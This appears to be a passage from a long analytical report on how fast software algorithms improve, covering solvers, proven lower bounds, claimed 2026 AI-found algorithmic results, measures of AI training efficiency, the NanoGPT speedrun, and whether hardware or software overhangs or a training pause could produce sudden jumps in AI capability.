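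This measure works poorly for solvers, however. Sherry and Thompson score a family of algorithms as unimproved if its work still grows exponentially in the worst case, as it does for SAT and MIP solvers. Their rule would exclude all the practical gains in SAT and MIP, yet count Khachiyan's 1979 method for LP as a transformation, although it was too slow to use. The rule also leaves out approximate methods and better use of multicore chips. The share of practical programs that barely improved is therefore probably smaller than the survey's figure of nearly half.

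### The machine's peak speed

For a particular program, the firmest evidence often comes from the hardware. No program can run faster than its machine can do the arithmetic or deliver the data, so each method has a minimum time:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate) and (data moved ÷ memory speed)

Suppose a method needs 1 trillion operations and has to read 400 GB from memory. The machine can perform 100 billion operations per second and read 20 GB per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 10 seconds and the reading at least 20. If the program takes 60 seconds, improving the code without changing the method can make it at most three times faster. A forecaster who looked only at the arithmetic would expect up to a sixfold gain.

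By this calculation, Schardl's C program could become up to 330 times faster, while the tuned matrix libraries could gain only 11 percent.

### Shrinking gains

Another clue is how much each new release improves on the last. If every release adds a fixed fraction q as many doublings as the one before, and the latest added d doublings, then:

doublings left = d × q ÷ (1 − q)

Suppose three releases made a program 16, 4 and 2 times faster. Those are four, two and one doublings, so q is ½ and d is 1. The formula gives one more doubling in total, or a slack of 2.

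The estimate assumes that each release took about the same effort, but gains also shrink when a company moves half its engineers to another product. The estimate also covers only the current line of methods. For linear programming in the early 1980s, it would have shown almost no room for improvement.

New ideas may also help fewer and fewer instances. If a technique speeds up a share f of the instances by a factor g and doesn't affect the rest, it multiplies the geometric mean speed by g^f. A technique that doubles the speed of half the instances therefore makes the program 1.41 times as fast on average, while one that speeds up 2 percent of them twentyfold makes it only 1.06 times as fast. If most new techniques help only a small share of instances, the widely useful ones may have run out.

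SAT solvers have shown some signs that newer techniques help only certain problems. The 2023 competition winner, for example, beat its predecessor on the new problems but not on the previous year's. But the test set can also create this pattern, because nothing can noticeably speed up an instance that already takes a tenth of a second. Forecasters should therefore count only the instances that are still slow. A narrow technique may also be very valuable to the users whose problems it helps.

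### Proven lower bounds

A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm of some kind needs at least a certain number of steps. For example, suppose an algorithm sorts a list of n different items by comparing them in pairs. The list can be in n! orders, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. An algorithm that always works therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, a common method, needs at most about 18.95 million, so no comparison-based method can lower that maximum by more than about 2 percent.

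The bound applies only to algorithms that determine the order by comparing items. If the items are whole numbers from a small range, counting sort can tally how often each number occurs without comparing items. Sherry and Thompson put the number of steps at 4n, or 4 million for a million items. A forecaster has to check which algorithms a lower bound covers before relying on it.

Strong lower bounds for unrestricted computation are rare. Most supposed limits on algorithms have been conjectures, supported mainly by researchers' long failure to beat them. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes a recent proof that a circuit of simple logic gates for checking a list for duplicates needs a number of gates that grows faster than the list. Earlier proofs for problems of this kind had established only weaker bounds.

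### Supposed limits that fell in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke several of these supposed limits:

| Problem | Approximate steps, best earlier method | Approximate steps, new result |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 |
| Fourier transform of n samples | n log n | n √(log n) |
| Multiplying two n-bit numbers | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 2^−182) |
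| Multiplying two n-by-n matrices | n^2.372 | n^2.25 |

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Over decades, researchers had reduced the textbook running times only by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. They came to assume that nobody could do better, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

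The results for both problems appear in Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Known conversions turn each problem into counting triangles in a network, which amounts to computing selected entries of a matrix product. Fast matrix multiplication normally computes every entry. The new algorithm starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 recursive method, using an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, and skips the branches that contribute only to unwanted entries.

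The main ingredients were therefore more than forty years old. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Many of the conversions were also old, and researchers had devised them to show that problems were hard. Once one problem became easier, the same conversions gave faster algorithms for dozens of others.

Earlier proofs had shown that an algorithm for 3SUM needs about n² checks if it can learn about the numbers only by checking whether weighted sums of three of them are positive, negative or zero. If the sums can include six numbers, about n (log n)² checks are enough. For a million numbers, that is roughly 400 million checks instead of a trillion, although deciding which checks to make could take much more work. The gap was an early sign that the n² bound might not hold without the restriction.

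Alman and Vassilevska Williams list several related conjectures that the new technique left untouched, including the strong exponential time hypothesis, which sets a minimum on the work needed to solve SAT formulas in the worst case. By December, *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) listed a disproof of the ordinary exponential time hypothesis among recent AI results. The strong version implies the ordinary one, so the strong version is also false.

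The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and phones and medical scanners compute it constantly. Since 1965 the standard method, the fast Fourier transform, has taken about n log n operations for n values. OpenAI lowered that count very slightly in October 2026. In November it proved that n √(log n) operations are enough and that no method can do substantially better, as Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. The proof counts each weighted sum of two values as one operation and allows any weights. Earlier proofs that n log n was the limit relied on extra restrictions, such as a ban on weights larger than one.

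Integer multiplication depends on the same transform. A program splits each number into digits, transforms both lists, multiplies them entry by entry, transforms the result back and carries the digits. In 1971 Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that n log n steps was the best possible, and Harvey and van der Hoeven reached that figure in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Van der Hoeven told CNRS News "probably not" when asked whether anyone would find a faster method. The method OpenAI published in October reduces the power of log n from 1 to 1 − 2^−182. It saves work only by processing enormous batches of small transforms together.

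OpenAI's November result on matrix multiplication also includes a lower bound. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the result overturned the conjecture that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries. For the 4096-by-4096 matrices in Schardl's lecture, an exponent of 2 would suggest a possible 4,096-fold reduction from the schoolbook method's operation count, while an exponent of 2.25 would suggest a 512-fold reduction. Exponents describe growth and set no strict limit at a fixed size, but the proof ruled out much of the improvement that theorists had hoped for.

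### What the new exponents are worth

Ignoring constant factors, the gain for 3SUM is:

n² ÷ n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

For a million numbers, the speedup factor is 1.011, which reduces the count from 1 trillion steps to about 989 billion, a saving of 1.1 percent. For a billion numbers, the saving is 1.6 percent. Halving the work would require a list of 2^1,250 numbers, or about 10^376. For shortest paths in a network of 10,000 points, the saving is about half a percent. Koch and colleagues found that run times on one computer commonly vary by 25 percent or more, so a test would probably not detect gains this small.

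The gain for the Fourier transform looks more useful. For a signal of a million samples, the number of operations falls from roughly 20 million to about 4.5 million, since the square root of 20 is about 4.5. Maier notes that these counts leave out constant factors, and that the proof ignores the time spent moving data, which dominates the running time of real programs. By comparison, OpenAI's October method saves about five parts in 10^55 when multiplying billion-bit numbers.

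Constant factors can erase even a large theoretical gain. If a new method lowers the exponent by d but has a constant factor c times as large, it becomes faster only above this size:

break-even size = c^(1/d)

Karatsuba's method, discovered in 1960, lowered the exponent for multiplying integers from 2 to about 1.585. According to course notes from the University of Waterloo, it can beat the schoolbook method on numbers only ten computer words long, which implies that its constant factor is about 2.6 times as large. With the same ratio, the new 3SUM algorithm would break even at about 10^519 numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the algorithm's actual constants "enormous".

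### Theoretical and practical slack

A better growth rate usually brings a practical gain. Sherry and Thompson counted the steps, including constant factors, for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of their algorithm families, and the improvements were almost the same size as without the constants. Fast matrix multiplication was the main exception they discussed. Another is in *How fast can you multiply really big numbers?*, where Cook calculates that Martin Fürer's 2007 multiplication method overtakes its predecessor only for numbers of more than 2^64 bits, about 128 times as many as a billion dollars' worth of memory could hold.

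Most of the new AI-discovered algorithms seem to belong with these exceptions. Vitalik describes most of them as "galactic", meaning their constants are too large for them to be useful for inputs of any practical size.

The 2026 results weaken a common argument for calling a field mature, which is that experts have tried for decades to improve on its methods and failed. These results are not evidence that widely used programs have much room for improvement. An existing program for 3SUM or integer multiplication has almost the same practical room for improvement as it had before October. The reverse happened in MIP, where solvers became many times faster while their worst-case work still grew exponentially. Forecasters should therefore estimate the practical room for improvement from running times and hardware limits, and use theory mainly to see whether a much better method is possible.

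The supposed limits that were broken are also a selected sample. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems from across mathematics. OpenAI published results on 372 of them and counted 63 percent of those as full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems posed. Most of the results also agreed with what experts had expected. Harvey writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that most of the other remarkable claims in OpenAI's release "were at least supposed to be true", unlike the one about multiplication. Expert consensus that a method is close to optimal is still useful evidence, but much weaker than a proof.

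## Efficiency gains in AI during the investment surge

Researchers can compare two solvers by timing how long each takes to find the best answer to a problem. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training it on examples. After training, it is only better or worse at a task, with no finishing point to time. Researchers therefore have to choose a level of performance to hold fixed and a resource to measure. Recent estimates of how fast AI software improves range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because researchers make these choices differently.

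### Three measures of efficiency

The longest records cover the computation needed to train a network to a fixed level of performance. If one network reached 80 percent accuracy after 10²¹ arithmetic operations in 2020 and another reached it after 10²⁰ in 2022, efficiency rose tenfold. This measure leaves out the computation needed to run the finished network. It can also leave out computation that developers spent on other models. In distillation, they train a small model on the output of a larger one, and published figures usually include only the small model's training. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of its training computation, but could not have been made if BERT had not already been trained.

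*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of the fall. To remove the effect of margins, the team looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition keeps their prices near cost. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they estimated that software efficiency improved about threefold a year.

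The price of reaching a given test score has fallen at very different rates, depending on the score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. Its figures are for the price per token (a word or part of a word), while Gundlach and colleagues priced the whole test. The difference matters because newer models often write much longer answers. Falling prices may also partly reflect costs that developers have moved from running models to training them. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training computation can cut the computation for each answer about tenfold.

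Researchers can also measure how much data a model needs to learn a skill. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that this amount has fallen much in recent years and suggests that developers have mainly given models broader and better data. The *NanoGPT Slowrun* contest measures data efficiency by giving every entrant the same small dataset of 100 million tokens and unlimited computing time, so a method can win even if it uses an enormous amount of computation.

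### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine the growth of training computation with the growth of software efficiency:

effective compute = training computation × software efficiency gain since a reference date

Suppose a company trained a model with 10²⁴ operations in 2022 and another with 10²⁵ in 2024, and its 2024 software needs a fifth as much computation for the same performance. Matching the 2024 model with 2022 software would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company's effective compute rose 50-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does the same calculation for the whole industry, multiplying yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from larger hardware investment and 3-fold from software to get 11.25-fold, which it rounds down to tenfold.

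The formula assumes that better software saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Epoch AI points out that it also works badly for distillation. A company can use distillation to match an existing model with little computation, but that doesn't help it build a better model with its full computing budget.

### Estimates up to 2024

In an early estimate, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown tracked the computation needed to match AlexNet, the program that won the 2012 image-recognition contest for Geoffrey Hinton's team. The computation required fell 44-fold by 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months (7 years ÷ log₂(44)). However, AlexNet's accuracy soon became easy to reach, and solver tests show that easy problems usually gain least.

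In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to the results of many image-recognition networks. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95 percent range of 4 to 25 months.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* used a similar approach for 2012 to 2023. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of a text during a long first stage called pretraining. Their loss measures how bad these predictions are. Across 231 models, the pretraining computation needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The pace did not clearly slow after 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The study's first version estimated that the transformer made training seven times more efficient, equal to nearly two years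 of ordinary progress.

The statistical model assumes that every laboratory had equally good software at any date. But the laboratories with the largest computers may also have had the best software, in which case the data can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. Epoch AI, whose researchers worked on the study, describes a critique by Parker Whitfill as potentially devastating. The critique suggests that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

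### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks for language models often become too easy within a year or two, which makes it difficult to compare models over longer periods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, which can rank models that were never tested on the same benchmark. They then compared models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in the same family differ in size but share the same software and data, so the comparison shows the effect of computation alone.

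On average, multiplying training computation by e (about 2.72) added 0.168 points of capability. The leading models also improved by 0.297 points a year that extra computation could not explain. To get the same improvement from computation alone, developers would have had to multiply it by:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Software became about six times as efficient each year. This estimate is fragile because the separate estimates for the three families are 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

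MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line to the models that reached each level with the least computation. Many of these models matched a level that a larger model had already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

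Trend lines fitted to only a few models can give absurd estimates of efficiency gains. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026, including gains from the later stages of training, was that efficiency rises tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times.

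Controlled experiments give much lower figures. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment in which small models were trained from scratch using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. This is the closest equivalent in AI to running old and new solvers on one machine. Efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, doubling about every 18 months. But the largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than are used to train leading models.

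### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests why small experiments show such small efficiency gains. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates for 2012 to 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much extra computation the model needed. Multiplying the separate effects predicts a 21.7-fold efficiency advantage over an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer. The measured advantage was only 7.9-fold, because the improvements partly overlap.

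Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory, while a transformer can compare each token directly with many others. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to early transformers.

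The way developers divide their budgets also matters more at large scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional computation into bigger models rather than more text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study, from DeepMind, showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The older rule did little harm to small models but wasted computation on large ones, and correcting it was worth 3.7-fold by 2023. The other improvements in the analysis were worth about 2.6-fold, so the total is:

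352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000. Better data, other improvements outside the analysis, or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

If this account is right, AI has no single rate of software progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers trained with budgets that grow about fourfold a year. The transformers' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, while their advantage over a plain transformer stays at twofold. The 63 percent figure implies that a budget ten times as large makes the advantage over the LSTM about 2.2 times as large, even if nobody invents anything. That part of the measured progress would stop if budgets stopped growing.

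The extrapolation is the weak point of the analysis, because the largest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the earlier version of the analysis extrapolated its results across five orders of magnitude of computation. Better tuning might also have improved the large LSTMs, since few researchers have worked on scaling that design.

### Whether gains sped up as spending rose

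The strongest public sign of urgency in AI came in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and competitors rushed to respond. But spending was already growing quickly. *From AGI to ASI* reports that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade, and computation in the largest training runs about 4-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 5-fold for the most computation-intensive models. After ChatGPT, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, according to the figures that Ho and Whitfill used to estimate returns to research. The surge therefore raised an already high growth rate, which makes its effect harder to detect than if spending had been flat before.

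The 8.4-month halving time for 2012 to 2023 is hard to compare with MIRI's much faster figures for later years, because the later figures use a different method and include more than pretraining. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues allows a fairer test of acceleration because it applies one method throughout. On that scale, the leading models' rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 points a year around April 2024, about 17 months after ChatGPT's release.

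Part of that progress came from larger training runs. If training computation grew fourfold a year throughout, it contributed 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.23 points a year. What remains is the contribution of software:

| | Before April 2024 | After April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total progress (points a year) | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| From more training computation | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| From software | 0.12 | 0.46 |
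| Equivalent software efficiency gain | About 2-fold a year | About 15-fold a year |

The timing fits a response to the surge delayed by one to two years, but this is weak evidence. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. The conversion to efficiency also depends on the LLaMA families, which give inconsistent estimates. Much of the later progress came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The acceleration may therefore reflect one successful technique more than faster research overall, and the dates can't show how much the investment sped up that technique's development.

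Price data also don't show whether efficiency gains sped up. Epoch AI found that the fastest price declines were the most recent, but prices fall fastest for the highest benchmark scores, which models reached only recently.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest offers a cleaner record of efficiency gains because the task and the hardware stay fixed. In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, published a program that trained a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) invited others to reach the same loss faster, using the same stream of text. Training runs vary by chance, so entrants must submit enough runs to show that their method reliably reaches the target.

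| Date | Time (minutes) | Main changes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's program |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better tuning and a newer way of encoding word order |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 | The Muon optimizer |
| October 14, 2024 | 15.2 | Several updates to the network's design |
| November 6, 2024 | 8.2 | Shortcuts that carry information past some layers |
| November 19, 2024 | 5.0 | A new code library that handles much longer passages efficiently |
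| January 2025 | 3.0 | Lower-precision arithmetic and many smaller changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | New ways of representing word pairs, faster low-level code |
| May 2026 | 1.35 | An adjustable correction to how the network compares tokens |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | Further changes from an AI-driven effort |

Wang (2026) reports a NanoGPT speedrun record of 77.34 seconds, a 35-fold speedup in just over two years. On a logarithmic scale, half of that speedup had been achieved by November 10, 2024, less than six months after the start, when the record reached 7.2 minutes. The record then stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling again, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

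The rapid early gains came mostly from existing ideas. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by March 2026, when the total speedup was 31-fold. Ideas taken directly from papers or code libraries contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, substantially adapted ideas 3.0-fold and new inventions 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records used a new invention, the Muon optimizer. An optimizer determines how to change the model's parameters after each batch of text. Muon adjusts each change so that a few dominant directions don't crowd out the rest. Jordan estimates that this reduces the text needed for training by about a third, with less than 2 percent extra running time. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted it.

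Contestants began with a backlog of published ideas, as CPLEX's developers did in 1998, so the apparent rate of progress depends on the starting date. Efficiency doubled about every five months if the count begins with the contest. The essay *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* instead treats Karpathy's program as roughly equivalent to the software of 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. The gain is then spread over seven years, which gives 1.61-fold a year, or a doubling about every 17 months. The contest period shows how quickly programmers can apply a backlog, so the longer period is a better guide to how quickly researchers find new ideas.

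METR estimates from interviews with two leading contributors that each 1 percent reduction in training time takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Halving the training time would take about 69 of these improvements and cost about $170,000. METR was surprised to find that the effort per improvement had stayed fairly steady, although this finding depends partly on an AI model's guesses about how long each contribution took.

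djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how hard improvement had become by May 2026. Three students tried a couple of dozen ideas, and the one that set a record saved 0.6 seconds. Several alternative optimizers failed because they need more than 1,500 training steps to become useful, and the whole run takes only about that many. The contest can therefore reject methods that would help in longer runs. It can also reward methods that help less in larger models. When Jordan applied the software of October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell 2.5-fold, from $576 to $233. In the small contest, the same software was about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's.

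AI agents now take part too. In a related contest that mainly allows changes to the optimizer, they beat the human record of 2,990 training steps with 2,930, using about 14,000 GPU-hours (Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026)).

### Disagreements about what to count

The computation needed to pretrain a model to a fixed loss halved about every 8 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that training efficiency was rising fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found that running costs fell threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that these well-known figures are similar only by coincidence, because they measure different things. It attributes most of the fall in running costs to the distillation of ever-better large models.

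The largest dispute is over the role of better data. In an experiment reported by Dwarkesh Podcast, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 raised efficiency 12-fold, while improvements in models and training methods raised it 3.7-fold. Most of the data gain came from larger collections of web text and better filtering. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the gains that extra computation doesn't explain.

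*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* is more cautious. GPT-2's developers probably trained it on the same text about ten times, so some of the later saving came from using data more sensibly. The essay guesses that better data alone produced a roughly two- to fourfold saving over that period. Data filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text. Small experiments also understate the value of model changes whose main benefit is making very large training runs possible.

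Better data reduces the computation that training needs, so a forecast of total efficiency should include it. A forecast of what more programmers could achieve should treat data separately, because improving it can require paying experts to write examples, and developers can gain only so much by filtering the same web pages again.

Measures of efficiency based only on pretraining also miss gains from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions or reason. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built its main models for 18 months on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and improved them through post-training. A measure based only on pretraining would have recorded no progress in that period. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that early reasoning models brought gains on some benchmarks equivalent to about a tenfold increase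 in pretraining computation. Its *AI software progress* describes this gain as comparable to the transformer's.

Reasoning also makes each answer more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. When the researchers held the cost of running the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast.

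Whether a reasoning model is more efficient than an ordinary one can depend on how much people use it. Suppose an ordinary model takes 100 units of computation to train and 1 unit for every million answers. A reasoning model reaches the same score with 10 units of training but needs 10 units for every million answers. After 5 million answers, the reasoning model has used 60 units in total and the ordinary model 105. After 10 million, both have used 110, and beyond that the reasoning model uses more. Counting only training computation would give a tenfold gain however much the models were used.

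### How AI compares with solvers and chess engines

| Software | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| Leading AI models, all training (Ho and colleagues) | 5 months |
| Running costs of open-weight models, 2024–2025 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 8 months |
| Language models, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 15 months |
| Small language models, fixed data, 2019–2026 | 17 months |
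| Small language models, including better data, 2019–2025 | 18 months |
| Linear programming, 1988–2004 | 17 months |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to 13, 2013–2021 | 19 months |
| Mixed-integer programming, direct comparison, 1991–2007 | 31 months |
| SAT solvers, 2003 to 2016–2019 | About 36 months |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* concludes that language models improved faster than other software. Estimates based on published models of every size support this, but in tests that use little computation, AI software improved at about the same pace as chess engines and as linear programming in its best years.

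Growth in computing power explains part of the difference. Training computation for the largest models grew about fourfold a year, or roughly a millionfold in a decade, while the desktop computers in the solver study by Koch and colleagues became only about 20 times faster in two decades. AI developers therefore had far more opportunity to benefit from methods that help most at large scale. The factoring record shows the same effect to a smaller degree.

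Progress is also harder to measure in language models than in delivery routing, where a route that was optimal in 2005 is still optimal. Two models with the same benchmark score may differ greatly in other tasks, and developers can tune for a popular benchmark, as they do for public solver tests. When a benchmark becomes too easy, researchers have to move to another one and estimate how the two compare.

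Secrecy also makes efficiency gains in AI hard to measure. Researchers could rerun old commercial solvers, but nobody outside the leading AI companies can retrain their models, and the companies often don't disclose how much computation they used. Researchers can rebuild published methods, but these may be worse than the companies' private ones. The most reliable AI figures therefore come from small models with public software, while estimates for the models that receive most of the investment rely on guesses about how much computation went into them.

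## Whether unused gains could produce a sudden jump in AI capability

If AI software improves steadily, companies and governments can respond to each new ability as it appears. A sudden jump would leave them much less time. People who expect a jump often argue that AI has a hardware or software "overhang", meaning unused gains that a single advance could make available.

### Where the overhang arguments come from

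The argument about hardware grew out of a debate over when human-level AI would arrive. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the claim that human-level AI would arrive within about two decades after computers as powerful as the human brain became cheap. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarizes their argument that the speed of a singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by AI, depends on whether hardware or software was holding AI back.

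If hardware is the main obstacle to human-level AI, the first such AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so hardware will limit the pace of further progress. If software is the main obstacle, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find them, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg calls this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang". He and Shulman concluded that human-level AI would probably bring gradual change if it came early and sudden change if it came late.

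Sandberg suspected that software was the obstacle to progress in AI. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable improvement in AI. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, argued similarly that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run the first human-level AI much faster than human thought.

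Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a more general formula, which Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, uses to compare views of AI progress:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. An overhang lowers recalcitrance because the necessary computers or ideas already exist. Progress can then speed up even if nobody works harder.

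AI today looks more like Sandberg's hardware-limited case. Developers keep spending much more on chips each year, so they are unlikely to have a large stock of idle ones. But training a model takes far more computation than running one copy. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs 10, it can start 10,000 copies as soon as training ends.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that copies of a new model would replace copies of a slightly worse one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Mass copying can amplify a jump in quality, but only once the better software exists.

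### What a sudden release requires

Unused software gains can cause a jump only if they are large, something has kept developers from using them, and developers can then adopt them quickly. The 1998 release of CPLEX, which drew on decades of neglected theory, met all three conditions, since customers could benefit just by installing the new version.

The size of the unused gains in AI software is uncertain. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning methods of language models improved training efficiency less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026. This estimate excludes the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text. The gains from better code are also limited. A company that already uses 40 percent of its chips' peak arithmetic rate can gain at most 2.5-fold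 by using them more fully.

Byrnes checks his estimates against nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to match GPT-2 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from code tuned to the hardware and 8-fold from better data. The last three factors multiply to 100, so seven years of software progress, including better data, would have cut the cost of training a small model about 100-fold. This is a rough guide to how much efficiency developers could gain at once if they had left seven years of improvements unused.

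Large companies sometimes leave efficiency gains unused. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B took 30.8 million, about 11 times as many, on more powerful chips. LLaMA may be an unusually weak baseline. A commenter on MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress describes it as a case where a developer used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient software. Even so, Meta, one of the world's richest AI developers, used roughly ten times as much computing time as a rival with restricted access to chips.

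A sudden jump requires a reason for a large gain to stay unused, and in AI this is the hardest condition to meet. Many well-funded companies are looking for such gains, and a company that found one could train a better model with the same chips. But some gains are expensive to find. Byrnes suggests that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 partly because the mistake made little difference in small training runs, and finding it took many large ones.

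Success with the current approach can also discourage developers from trying others. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) expects the leading companies to avoid risky alternatives as long as larger language models keep bringing results. If those results stop, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try out proposals they already have "lying around". Those untried proposals would be a software overhang, although he expects the new approach to continue the old trend rather than leap ahead of it.

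Adoption could be fast. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computers to train a new kind of model at large scale soon after its invention. Users of linear programming software, by contrast, waited about seven years to benefit from Karmarkar's method.

### Whether a pause would build up an overhang

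One argument against pausing the growth of AI training runs is that chips and software would keep improving during the pause, so capability would jump when the pause ended. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the related argument that AGI may be safest if it arrives early but gradually, and treats the question as especially important for OpenAI.

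Suppose training computation normally grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, and governments freeze the size of training runs for two years. If companies keep buying chips and improving software at the usual pace, their first run after the freeze could use 16 times the computation with software nine times as efficient, so effective compute would rise 144-fold in one step. After a five-year freeze, the step would be about 250,000-fold.

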